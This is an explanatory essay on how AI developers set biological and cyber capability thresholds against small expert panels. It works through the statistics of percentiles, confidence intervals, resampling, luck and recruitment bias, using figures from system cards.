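# Small expert panels as the yardstick for AI capability thresholds: statistics, choice of line and reporting

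## How does a panel of experts become a capability threshold?

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for abilities that could cause great harm if misused, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A test score is hard to interpret on its own, so the companies often give the same test to human experts and check whether the model does better. The experts form a panel, and the score the model has to beat is the line. Panels can be small. In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, relied on one with twelve members.

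The comparison is one part of a safety framework, a document in which a developer commits to adding safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its Responsible Scaling Policy. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, a statement from September 2026, that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. That required more safeguards, and according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, isolated its systems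 more strictly and began to monitor everything the model does inside the company.

### From words to a score

Frameworks describe capability thresholds in words. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold covers models that could meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. Its Critical threshold covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar pair. A model reaches CB-1 (CB is short for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

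None of these descriptions contains a number, so a test score can't be compared with them directly. TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, shows how a panel of experts can help. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves. They then made three questions from each protocol by introducing an error, such as a wrong way of homogenising a sample, and describing the failed result. The task is to find the mistake and correct it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48.44% on the 156 questions. That score is hard to interpret alone, because the questions might be easy, or so obscure that a working microbiologist gets only one in five right. But twelve independent experts with PhDs also took the test, and from their results OpenAI put the 80th percentile, meaning the score that 80% of experts fall below, at 36.4%. The model therefore seems to do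 better on this kind of problem than most people who do the work for a living.

The High threshold is about novices, so a comparison with experts bears on it only through a hypothesis. OpenAI supposes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is hands-on laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing and seldom write down). If that's right, a model that troubleshoots as well as a good scientist could supply much of what the novice lacks. This is plausible, but the novice also has to ask the right question and notice a wrong answer, and a written test doesn't measure either skill.

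Developers can also set a line without a panel. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic uses a score of 0.80. For a test about whether modified virus shells will assemble, it uses the score of an existing program, the protein language model ESM-2. OpenAI sets some of its Critical lines partly by surveying experts who don't take the test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, a blog post (Turner, 2026), quotes OpenAI as having no threshold yet for a simulated laboratory-automation test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model. A panel makes a line easier for outsiders to understand, because most readers have some idea of what it means to outscore virologists, while few know what 0.80 on a virology task amounts to.

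### From recruitment to a verdict

The developer first decides who counts as an expert. For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which tests the ability to repair faulty versions of published protocols, OpenAI used scientists with a PhD and more than a year of laboratory experience. Anthropic uses a panel that its partner Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has built up since 2018 from people at the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic in one place calls them "candidates", which suggests a hiring exercise. Each panel is a sample from all the experts the developer could have recruited, and the developer wants to learn about that larger population.

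Next the experts take the test, ideally under conditions that a model can also be given. Dyno's task is to study a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones that score as high as possible. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The models had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic also ran a version in which the models had 24 hours and could read eight graded attempts by an earlier model. No human had such help, so Anthropic drops the human comparison for that version.

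The next step is grading, and the choice of rule strongly affects the experts' score. Both companies use a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Even four statements allow sixteen combinations, so guessing rarely earns credit. The experts' mean score was only 22.1%, and the same experts would have scored much higher under a more lenient rule.

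The developer now has a score for each expert and has to reduce these scores to one number. It can take the average, a high percentile or the best score. On the virology test, Anthropic uses the average, 22.1%, while OpenAI uses an estimate of the 80th percentile, 31%. A model that scored 25% would therefore beat the expert baseline at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. OpenAI also uses a consensus baseline for a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. It takes the panel's most common answer to each question and scores those answers as if one person had given them. The result is 80%, which may be higher than any panel member's own score.

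Last, the developer compares the model's score with the line, but refusals complicate the comparison. Models often decline to answer questions about dangerous biology, which lowers their scores without making them less able. OpenAI therefore also reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts refusals as successes and so gives an upper bound. On the tacit-knowledge test, this adjustment determines whether Astra crosses the 80% line. Astra scored 63.33% (38 of 60 questions) before the adjustment and 90% (54 questions) after it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) instead leaves out refused questions. Applied to Astra's result, that method would give roughly 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the line.

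Models also vary from one attempt to the next. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 eight times on the RNA task and compared the mean score with its lines. One run beat the best human participant at prediction, but a single run doesn't count as a pass under that rule.

### The statistics in one small example

Suppose five virologists take a test and score 22%, 28%, 30%, 40% and 55%.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people, which is 175 / 5 = 35%. The median is the middle score, 30%. The best virologist's score pulls the mean above the median. If she had scored 95%, the mean would have risen to 43% and the median would have stayed at 30%.

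A percentile extends the idea of the median, which is the 50th percentile. With five people, the 80th percentile should have four scores below it and one above, so it lies between 40% and 55%. Its exact value depends on the convention, and three common ones give 43%, 47.5% and 52%. With thousands of people, the conventions agree almost perfectly.

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from the mean. Here the differences from the mean are −13, −7, −5, 5 and 20, and their squares add up to 668. Dividing by four, one less than the number of people, gives 167, and the square root of that is about 12.9 percentage points.

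The standard error measures how much the mean would vary from one panel of five to another. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the panel's size, which here is 12.9 / √5, or about 5.8 points. A bigger panel shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly the same, because recruiting more experts doesn't make them more alike.

A 95% confidence interval extends from the mean in each direction by the standard error times a factor that depends on the panel's size (2.78 for five people, close to 1.96 for a large panel). This gives 35 ± 16, or 19% to 51%, provided that experts' scores roughly follow a bell curve. If someone drew many panels from the expert population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's true mean. The interval concerns only the mean, not the range in which 95% of experts score.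 A line at the 80th percentile has its own uncertainty, which is usually larger.

Suppose a model scores 45% on this test. That is above the mean, the median and one version of the 80th percentile, but below the other two versions and the best virologist's score.

### Panels in use

These are the panels behind four tests in the two companies' cards of September 2026.

| Card | Test | Panel size | Line |
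|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 80th percentile (31%) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 80th percentile (54%) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 80th percentile (36.4%) |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | RNA prediction and design | 57 | 75th percentile; top participant |

The 31% is a slight approximation. SecureBio had published a figure of 30.8% for the 78th percentile, which OpenAI rounded up and used as the 80th.

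These tests were still in use in the autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026), which covers a life sciences model, has sections on ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and virology troubleshooting. By then the best models scored far above some of the human scores. SecureBio's December 2026 report gives GPT-6.2 Astra about 61% on the virology test, on a chart that puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. With a gap that large, it hardly matters whether the line is at 22% or 31%.

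### What a crossing decides

OpenAI calls a line of this kind an "indicative threshold". Crossing it is evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold, but does not settle the matter. The determination also draws on experts' attempts to get dangerous help out of the model and on studies of how much a model helps people in a real laboratory.

GPT-6 Astra crossed three of the four lines in the High category if refusals count as successes, and two if they don't. It stayed below the ProtocolQA line either way. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests the model passed may be saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart. It decided to treat the model as High "precautionarily" and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the next card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to rate the successor High in biology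 as well, although by his reading its results on the High-level tests were slightly worse.

Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, even though the model beat the 75th percentile of the 57 participants at both prediction and design, and the 90th at prediction. Anthropic also concluded that the model matches the top performers in the American job market on this sort of task. But the company calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient", and it gave a lot of weight to the experts who had worked with the model directly. They found that it rarely had a new idea, went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, and made errors that only a specialist would catch.

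Some of the evidence from people pointed the other way. In a planning exercise about a hypothetical engineered crop disease, teams of biologists worked with the model's help, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in that scenario. Anthropic had to judge how much weight to give this result, since no score on the RNA task could have settled that, and a reader could reasonably give it more weight than Anthropic did.

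The exact position of a line matters most when a model scores close to it and there is little other evidence. Among OpenAI's High tests, ProtocolQA is the most likely example. Astra's refusal-adjusted score was 45.37%, less than nine points below the 54% line. That line is based on the scores of 19 people, and a different 19 might have produced a different line.

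## How far would the line move if other experts had been recruited?

How far the line moves from one panel to another depends mainly on the size of the panel and on how much experts' scores differ. To isolate the effect of who is recruited, suppose for now that each expert would get the same score if she took the test again. In practice her score would vary, and that noise adds to the movement estimated below.

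As a rough guide, if the scores in a population of experts have a standard deviation of 12 points, an 80th percentile estimated from a panel of twelve will typically miss the population's true value by four or five points. About one panel in twenty will miss it by nine or more.

### The mean

The mean is the easiest case. Its 95% confidence interval, as in the earlier example, is

mean ± t × s / √n

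where s is the panel's standard deviation, n is its size, and the factor t comes from Student's t distribution. The factor is larger than 1.96 because s is itself an estimate, and a small panel can easily happen to consist of people with similar scores. It is 2.20 for twelve experts, 2.10 for 19 and 2.03 for 36. After division by √n, the interval extends 0.64 standard deviations either side of the mean for twelve experts, 0.48 for 19 and 0.34 for 36.

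The 36 experts who took the virology test had a mean score of 22.1%, which Anthropic uses as its line. OpenAI also quotes a 78th percentile of 30.8% for the same panel, which allows a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the 78th percentile is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the gap of 8.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 11.3 points. The interval is then 22.1 ± 2.03 × 11.3 / 6, or roughly 18% to 26%. SecureBio's figure for the experts has also varied slightly, from 22.6% in a table in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) to 21.6% in SecureBio's report of December 2026. Each differs from 22.1% by half a point, which is small compared with the four points either way that come from the choice of experts.

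The formula is exact only if scores follow a bell curve, but it works fairly well for other shapes because averages of many scores come close to a bell curve even when the scores themselves don't. The approximation is usually good enough with 36 experts, but it may not be with five if one of them is an outlier.

### A percentile

One method for percentiles works for any distribution of scores. By definition, an expert drawn at random has an 80% chance of scoring below the population's 80th percentile. So in a panel of n experts, the number who score below it, B, follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and q = 0.8, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

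Now rank the panel's scores from lowest to highest. The r-th score is below the percentile exactly when at least r experts are below it. The s-th score is above the percentile exactly when at most s − 1 experts are below it. An interval from the r-th to the s-th ranked score therefore contains the percentile with probability

P(r ≤ B ≤ s − 1).

Tied scores can only raise this probability. Statisticians call the interval distribution-free, since the shape of the population's scores doesn't enter into the calculation.

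The five virologists in the earlier example scored between 22% and 55%, and each had an even chance of being above or below the population's median. The range of their scores misses the median only if all five fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%. The full range is therefore a 93.75% confidence interval for the median, and a 95% interval requires at least six experts. With six, the probability of a miss falls to 2 × 0.5⁶, about 3.1%, but the interval still has to run from the lowest score to the highest. With twelve, the interval from the third-ranked to the tenth-ranked score is enough, at a confidence level of 96.1%.

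High percentiles are harder to estimate, because few members of a small panel score near them. The chance that all five virologists are below the population's 80th percentile is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

### TroubleshootingBench

TroubleshootingBench has the smallest panel of the tests in the table above, with twelve experts. OpenAI wanted the test's 52 protocols to cover procedures that can't be found online, so scientists who adapted a published protocol had to change at least several steps. Other experts then reviewed the 156 questions. The line is 36.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as successes.

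We don't know the 80th percentile of all the scientists who could have been recruited, but the binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible split of the twelve panel members above and below it.

| Experts in a panel of 12 who score below the population's 80th percentile | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12 | 6.9% |
| 11 | 20.6% |
| 10 | 28.3% |
| 9 | 23.6% |
| 8 | 13.3% |
| 7 | 5.3% |
| 6 or fewer | 1.9% |

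The top row causes the trouble. In 0.8¹², or about 6.9%, of panels, all twelve experts are below the percentile that the developer wants to estimate. Even the best score is then too low to be an upper limit, and there is no higher score to use. The best score works as an upper limit in only 93.1% of panels. So for twelve experts no distribution-free 95% upper limit exists, apart from the trivial one of 100%. (Fourteen would be just enough.)

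The seventh-lowest score can serve as a lower limit, because at least seven of the twelve experts score below the 80th percentile in 98.1% of panels. With 95% confidence, then, we can conclude from the ranks only that the 80th percentile is between the seventh-lowest score and a perfect score.

The line depends on very few people. Common formulas place the 80th percentile of twelve scores between the ninth and the eleventh, so only two or three experts scored above 36.4%. If two of them had not taken part, the line could have been considerably lower. OpenAI gives the line but not the twelve scores, so a reader can't tell whether Astra beat the whole panel. It would have if the best expert scored 40%, but if the best expert scored 60%, Astra's unadjusted score would fall well inside the panel's range.

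Larger panels do better:

| Test | Experts | Interval for the 80th percentile | Probability that it contains the percentile | Chance that the whole panel is below the percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 7th-ranked score to 100% | 98.1% | 6.9% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 12th-ranked to best score | 96.2% | 1.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 24th-ranked to 34th-ranked score | 96.6% | 0.03% |

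With 19 experts, the interval has an upper limit, but that limit is the best expert's score. The panel needs 36 experts before the interval excludes the highest score, so that one brilliant or lucky recruit no longer determines the limit.

OpenAI also reported in the GPT-5 card that the median score of the 19 ProtocolQA experts was 42%. The median of 19 scores is the tenth, so the twelfth, which is the lower limit for the 80th percentile, must be between 42% and the 54% line. Astra's refusal-adjusted 45.37% could be on either side of that limit. Without the ranked scores, the distribution-free method can't show whether Astra is clearly below the 80th percentile or only below this panel's estimate of it.

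However, OpenAI has labelled the 54% in two different ways. Its cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 called it a "consensus expert baseline", but since the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) it has been the "80th-percentile expert performance". The binomial calculation doesn't apply to a consensus baseline, which is nobody's individual score. The two statistics can also be far apart. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI gave a consensus baseline of 80% and an 80th percentile of 63%. The label on the virology figure of 22.1% changed too, from a median in the two older cards to a mean in the newer ones. Perhaps one set of labels is a mistake, but anyone who computes an interval has to know which statistic the number is.

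### What a bell curve adds

With twelve experts, a useful upper limit requires an assumption about the people the developer didn't recruit. The usual one is that experts' scores follow a normal distribution. The 80th percentile is then 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, and all twelve scores, including the low ones, help to estimate it. An exact calculation, using the noncentral t distribution, gives a 95% interval for the 80th percentile from 0.27 to 1.78 standard deviations above the panel's mean.

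If the line of 36.4% is 0.84 standard deviations above the panel's mean, the interval extends from 0.57 standard deviations below the line to 0.94 above it. OpenAI doesn't give the panel's standard deviation, so the interval's width in percentage points is unknown. The interval would be about 31% to 46% if the standard deviation were 10 points, and about 28% to 50% if it were 15. Astra's 48.44% would be above the interval if the standard deviation were less than roughly 13 points, and inside it if the standard deviation were larger.

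The other two panels give some idea of which is more realistic. The virology figures implied a standard deviation of about 11 points. For ProtocolQA, a median of 42% and an 80th percentile of 54% imply about 14, if "80th percentile" is the right label. The tests are different and the method is crude, but the two estimates fall on either side of 13, so the published figures don't settle whether Astra's unadjusted score is outside the interval around the line. The refusal-adjusted score of 63.46% is much further from the line. It would be inside the interval only if the standard deviation were about 29 points or more, and a bell curve that wide would put about a third of experts below zero.

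The same assumption narrows the interval for ProtocolQA. With 19 experts, a mean of about 42% and a standard deviation of 14 points, the interval for the 80th percentile is about 47% to 64%. Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 45.37% is just below that interval, so on this calculation the model is below the 80th percentile.

These narrower intervals depend on the assumption that expert scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, the intervals can be wrong, and twelve scores are too few to reveal the error. Suppose that three quarters of the expert population score around 20%, and that the other quarter, who work on this kind of problem, score around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each group. The true 80th percentile is then about 46%, but a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the whole population has its 80th percentile at about 39%. Recruiting a thousand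 experts would not remove this seven-point error, because it comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

Suppose the developer recruits twelve experts from this invented population and sets the line at the third-highest score instead of using a bell curve. In 39% of panels, two or fewer members are specialists, so the third-highest score belongs to a generalist and is usually below 30%. In the other 61%, it belongs to a specialist and is usually above 40%. Recruiting a third specialist could therefore raise the line by almost twenty points.

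Real populations are probably less extreme, but a long tail of high scores is plausible on a hard test, because nobody can score below zero while a few people who know the material very well can score far above the rest. The bell curve is a reasonable working assumption for the middle of the range, but it is least trustworthy in the upper tail, where developers place their lines.

### Resampling the panel

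The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. An analyst draws twelve scores at random from the panel's twelve, allowing repeats, and computes their 80th percentile. She does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The bootstrap works tolerably well for a mean unless the panel is very small. It has a basic flaw for a high percentile, because no resampled panel can contain a score higher than the best one in the real panel. If the tenth-lowest of twelve scores is used to estimate the 80th percentile, the 95% bootstrap interval runs from the seventh-lowest score to the best. By the binomial formula, that interval contains the true percentile in only 91.2% of panels. Its upper limit is too low in 6.9% of panels instead of the intended 2.5%, so the method tends to make the experts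 look weaker than they are.

The problem is much worse at higher percentiles. In 54% of panels of twelve, every expert is below the population's 95th percentile (0.95¹² = 0.54), so a bootstrap upper limit for that percentile would be too low more often than not.

OpenAI uses a bootstrap for the model's score. In the GPT-5 card, it described resampling the model's attempts at each problem and warned that the resulting intervals can be too tight for very small datasets, because they leave out most of the variation between problems. It repeated the warning for GPT-5.2. The warning is fair, but the calculation doesn't include the experts. A reader who sees a 95% interval around a model's score may think it covers the comparison with the human line, when it covers only the chance variation in the model's attempts at a fixed set of questions.

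### Who ends up on the panel

All these intervals depend on the panel being a random sample. Every expert in the population must have had the same chance of being chosen, and choosing one must not have made choosing another more likely. No developer has a complete list of virologists to draw from. Staff instead ask people they know, those people suggest colleagues, and a contractor may advertise for the rest.

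Recruitment by referral makes members of a panel resemble one another. Suppose twelve experts come from four laboratories, three from each. If scores within a laboratory have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the panel's mean grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6. The mean is then only as precise as one from 12 / 1.6 = 7.5 independent experts, and an interval calculated for twelve independent experts is too narrow. An analyst could correct for this if she knew who had referred whom.

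It's harder to deal with a panel whose members differ systematically from the experts the developer has in mind. The people with the most laboratory experience may be too busy to spend hours on a test. Volunteers may be unusually confident, or may need the money. The panel that Dyno Therapeutics assembled for Anthropic's RNA task seems to consist of job candidates, and a hiring exercise would miss experts who are content in their current jobs. If the twelve test-takers on TroubleshootingBench came from the same professional circle as the people who wrote the protocols, shared habits may have made the answers easier to guess. OpenAI describes the twelve only as independent experts with PhDs, so we can't tell whether they did.

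Confidence intervals don't account for the error that comes from recruiting unrepresentative experts, and a bigger panel can make the interval more misleading. Suppose the people a developer recruits have an 80th percentile six points below that of the experts it means to describe. With twelve recruits, the interval is so wide that it may well include the right value anyway, whereas with 1,200 it would extend only about one point either side of a value that is six points too low.

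The direction of the bias matters for safety. If the panel is weaker than the intended population, the line is too low, so a model crosses it early and the developer adds safeguards sooner than it needed to. A stronger panel sets the line too high, and a dangerous model may stay below it. A developer that can't avoid bias might therefore prefer a slightly weak panel, though it could no longer call the line the 80th percentile of experts in general.

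A reader can't judge any of this without knowing how the developer found its experts, and that information is often missing. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI models. They argue that the methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and models reliably. The most useful remedy for recruitment bias is for the developer to define the expert population before it starts recruiting, and to report how many people it invited, how many accepted and how many finished.

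Anyone who claims that a model scoring above 36.4% troubleshoots better than most PhD scientists has to treat the twelve scientists whose scores set that line as a sample. A developer could instead treat 36.4% as simply a number it chose, which would have no sampling error. Some lines do work this way, such as Anthropic's 0.80 on two virology tasks. But then a score above 36.4% would not show that the model outperforms most PhD scientists, and the reason for testing experts was to give the number a meaning.

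### One panel for many models

OpenAI published the 36.4% line with GPT-5 in August 2025 and used the same twelve experts and the same line for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. This is understandable, because collecting expert scores is slow and expensive. It also makes comparisons between models cleaner. Astra scored 0.44 points higher than the 48.0% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, and that difference doesn't depend on the experts. With a new panel for each model, a later model might cross the line only because its experts happened to be weaker.

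The drawback is that any error the twelve experts introduced applies to every verdict. If the population's 80th percentile is really 44%, the line is 7.6 points too low for both GPT-5 and Astra.

Testing more models against the same panel does not reduce the error in the line. Suppose a developer tests five models and wants to know by how much they exceed the experts' 80th percentile on average. Each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, and the line has one of 4.5 points. If each model were compared with a separate panel, all the errors would partly cancel, and the standard error of the average margin would be √((2² + 4.5²) / 5), or about 2.2 points. If all five are compared with one panel, only the models' errors partly cancel, and the standard error is √(2² / 5 + 4.5²), or about 4.6 points. With a hundred models, it would still be about 4.5 points.

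GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all scored above 36.4%, but that line comes from a single measurement of twelve experts. The three results are therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI's models have overtaken most experts at this task than three independent comparisons would be. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggested that noise and a saturated test could explain the drop. Running the models again would reduce that sort of noise, but the line would still depend on the same twelve experts.

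The shared error could matter more on ProtocolQA, where the models OpenAI tested for the GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and Astra cards all scored below the 54% line, by contrast. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, and Astra scored 41.36% before the adjustment for refusals. Both scores are close to the experts' median of 42%. If the 19 scientists were an unusually strong group and the true 80th percentile is nearer 45%, the recent models were much closer to the line than the cards suggest, and Astra would already be above it with refusals counted as successes. The bell-curve interval makes a true value that low unlikely, but it is calculated from the same 19 people's scores.

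## Why do experts on the same test score so differently?

One expert may score 45% on a biology test and another 25% because the first knows more, got more questions from her own field, spent twice as long on the test, or was lucky. Each of these widens the spread of a panel's scores and so raises any line set near the top of the panel, although a developer would want the line to reflect skill and not luck.

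### Speciality, tools and effort

The twelve experts whose scores set OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench line hold PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The scientists who wrote the protocols came from the same four fields, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so most of the twelve probably faced many questions outside their own field.

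Suppose every expert can answer 60% of the questions in her own field and 20% of the others. If half the questions are about virology and a tenth are about protein engineering, a virologist can expect to score 40% and a protein engineer 24%. The two are equally good in their own fields. The 16-point gap comes from the mix of questions, so a longer test with the same mix wouldn't close it.

People's knowledge is uneven even within a single field. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in medical education showing that a doctor's performance on one case hardly predicts performance on the next, a finding called case specificity. In one cited study of 6,342 medical students, about 80% of the error variance arose at the level of individual questions.

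Scores also depend on the tools experts use and the effort they make. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave experts three tasks that combine biology with programming. The experts needed a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning and at least two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. Some still made programming mistakes. For two of the tasks, biologists would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand instead of writing a program. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have raised later scores, because some experts would have spent more time checking their work.

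When experts have to work in an unfamiliar way, their scores partly measure how well they cope with it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that a panel without enough time, suitable tools or strong incentives can set the baseline too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

### Luck over few questions

Luck is the one source of spread that a simple formula can estimate. Call an expert's ability p: the share of questions she would answer correctly if she could take every question of this kind. If each expert answers m questions and each answer is either right or wrong, then

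variance of observed scores = variance of abilities + average of p(1 − p) / m.

Skill, speciality and effort all go into the variance of abilities, or between-expert variance. The last term is question noise, and it shrinks as the test gets longer. It is a slight overestimate when everyone answers the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together and doesn't spread them apart. (Models that treat experts and questions jointly can separate out that part.)

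The formula applies the law of total variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same law to split the uncertainty in an AI model's score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how to estimate the two parts separately. This is easier with a model, because it can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. An expert remembers the question, so an analyst usually has to calculate the randomness in her answers instead of measuring it.

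Suppose that twelve experts all have an ability of exactly 30%, and each answers 20 questions. All the variance in their scores then comes from luck. It equals 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.0105, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 points. The apparent 80th percentile, 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, is therefore about 39%. The best of twelve scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, or about 47%. In 45% of such panels, at least one expert gets half or more of the questions right and appears exceptional. The median stays near 30%, because luck moves about as many experts up as down.

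More questions reduce the illusion, but slowly:

| Questions per expert | Standard deviation from luck | Apparent 80th percentile | Apparent best of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 39% | 47% |
| 52 | 6.4 points | 35% | 40% |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 33% | 35% |

Noise therefore tends to raise lines set at high percentiles and barely moves the median, whereas a new panel in the previous section could have moved the line in either direction. A model with a true ability of 36% is better than everyone on the invented panel, yet on 20 questions it would usually score below the apparent 80th percentile. A line that is too high is worse for safety than one that is too low, and a panel that is too strong causes the same error.

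On TroubleshootingBench, luck probably raises the 80th-percentile line only slightly. The twelve experts each answered 52 of the 156 questions, one per protocol. Suppose again that their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. With the line at 36.4%, the mean would be about 28%, and luck would account for a variance of 0.28 × 0.72 / 52, or about 39 squared percentage points. The observed variance is 100, which leaves 61 for ability, a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The 80th percentile of ability is then 28 + 0.84 × 7.8, or about 34.6%, nearly two points below the line. If the observed standard deviation were 15 points, the difference would be only about one point. In both cases, GPT-6 Astra's 48.44% is well above the corrected line.

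Luck could matter much more on the virology test, where the 36 experts had a mean of 22.1% and an estimated standard deviation of 11.3 points. If each expert had answered only 14 questions, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 11.1 points, and there would be almost no evidence that some were better than others. With 100 questions each, luck would give 4.1 points, and most of the spread would come from real differences in ability. So the 31% line could be close to the true 80th percentile or several points above it, depending on how many questions each expert answered.

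### Shrinking the scores

Luck can't be removed from one expert's score, but the rest of the panel's scores help to estimate how large its effect is. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates this with coins. Suppose a great many coins are each flipped twice, and about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter tails both times, and half one of each. Fair coins would produce this result, whereas matching pairs would be more common if many of the coins were biased. So a coin that landed heads twice is almost certainly close to fair, even though its own two flips suggest that it always lands heads.

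The same reasoning applied to a panel is called shrinkage. It moves each score towards the panel's mean:

corrected score = mean + R × (score − mean)

Here R, which specialists in educational testing call reliability, is the variance of abilities divided by the variance of observed scores. In the panel where everyone has an ability of 30%, R is zero, and every corrected score equals the mean. In the TroubleshootingBench example, R is 61 / 100 = 0.61. An expert who scored 44%, 16 points above the mean of 28%, gets a corrected score of 28 + 0.61 × 16, or about 38%.

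This is a good estimate for each individual, but it makes the group look too uniform. The corrected scores have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with 7.8 for the abilities, so a percentile taken from them would be too low. Multiplying the percentile's distance from the mean by the square root of R, which is 0.78, gives the right correction. The 36.4% line then becomes 28 + 0.78 × 8.4, or about 34.6%, the same as before.

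Shrinkage assumes, among other things, that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. Three questions about the same protocol would violate this assumption, because an expert who happens to know the protocol will do well on all three. OpenAI avoids this by asking one question per protocol. Shrinkage also assumes that the experts belong to a single population, so that the panel's mean is a sensible estimate of an expert's ability when their score is mostly noise.

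R is also an estimate, and a very rough one with only twelve experts. An observed standard deviation of 10 points is compatible with a population value anywhere from about 7 to 17, so R could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. In the invented panel of equals, the observed variance would be smaller than the luck term more than half the time. Subtracting would then give a negative variance, which the analyst would have to replace with zero. With so few people, shrinkage is more useful for judging how far luck might have raised a line than for publishing a corrected line to one decimal place.

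### Mixed panels

If a panel contains two kinds of expert, shrinking all their scores towards the same mean can make the estimates worse. One example is ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, in which experts design short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence. Twelve experts took it, and their mean score was 0.33 out of 1, with a standard error of 0.12.

None of the twelve experts scored close to the mean of 0.33. Liu and colleagues don't list the individual scores, but they give each AI model's percentile among the experts, which is enough to work the scores out approximately. Seven experts scored about zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. These scores reproduce both the mean and the standard error.

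A model could score anything from 0.05 to 0.70 on this task and beat the same seven people. Just above that range, a small improvement can raise a model's percentile sharply. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and is at the 58th percentile, while another model scored 0.76 and is at the 92nd.

The two clusters may separate biologists who program well from those who don't. Liu and colleagues list coding ability, motivation and knowledge of biology among the likely reasons for the spread. The scoring might also have contributed, if a single fault in a program could ruin an otherwise sensible design. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

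Twelve people are also too few to show how large each cluster is in the expert population. Five of the twelve were in the upper cluster, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 72% for that cluster's share of the population. If the share were 15%, the population's 80th percentile would be about zero, whereas at 72% even the median expert would score 0.75.

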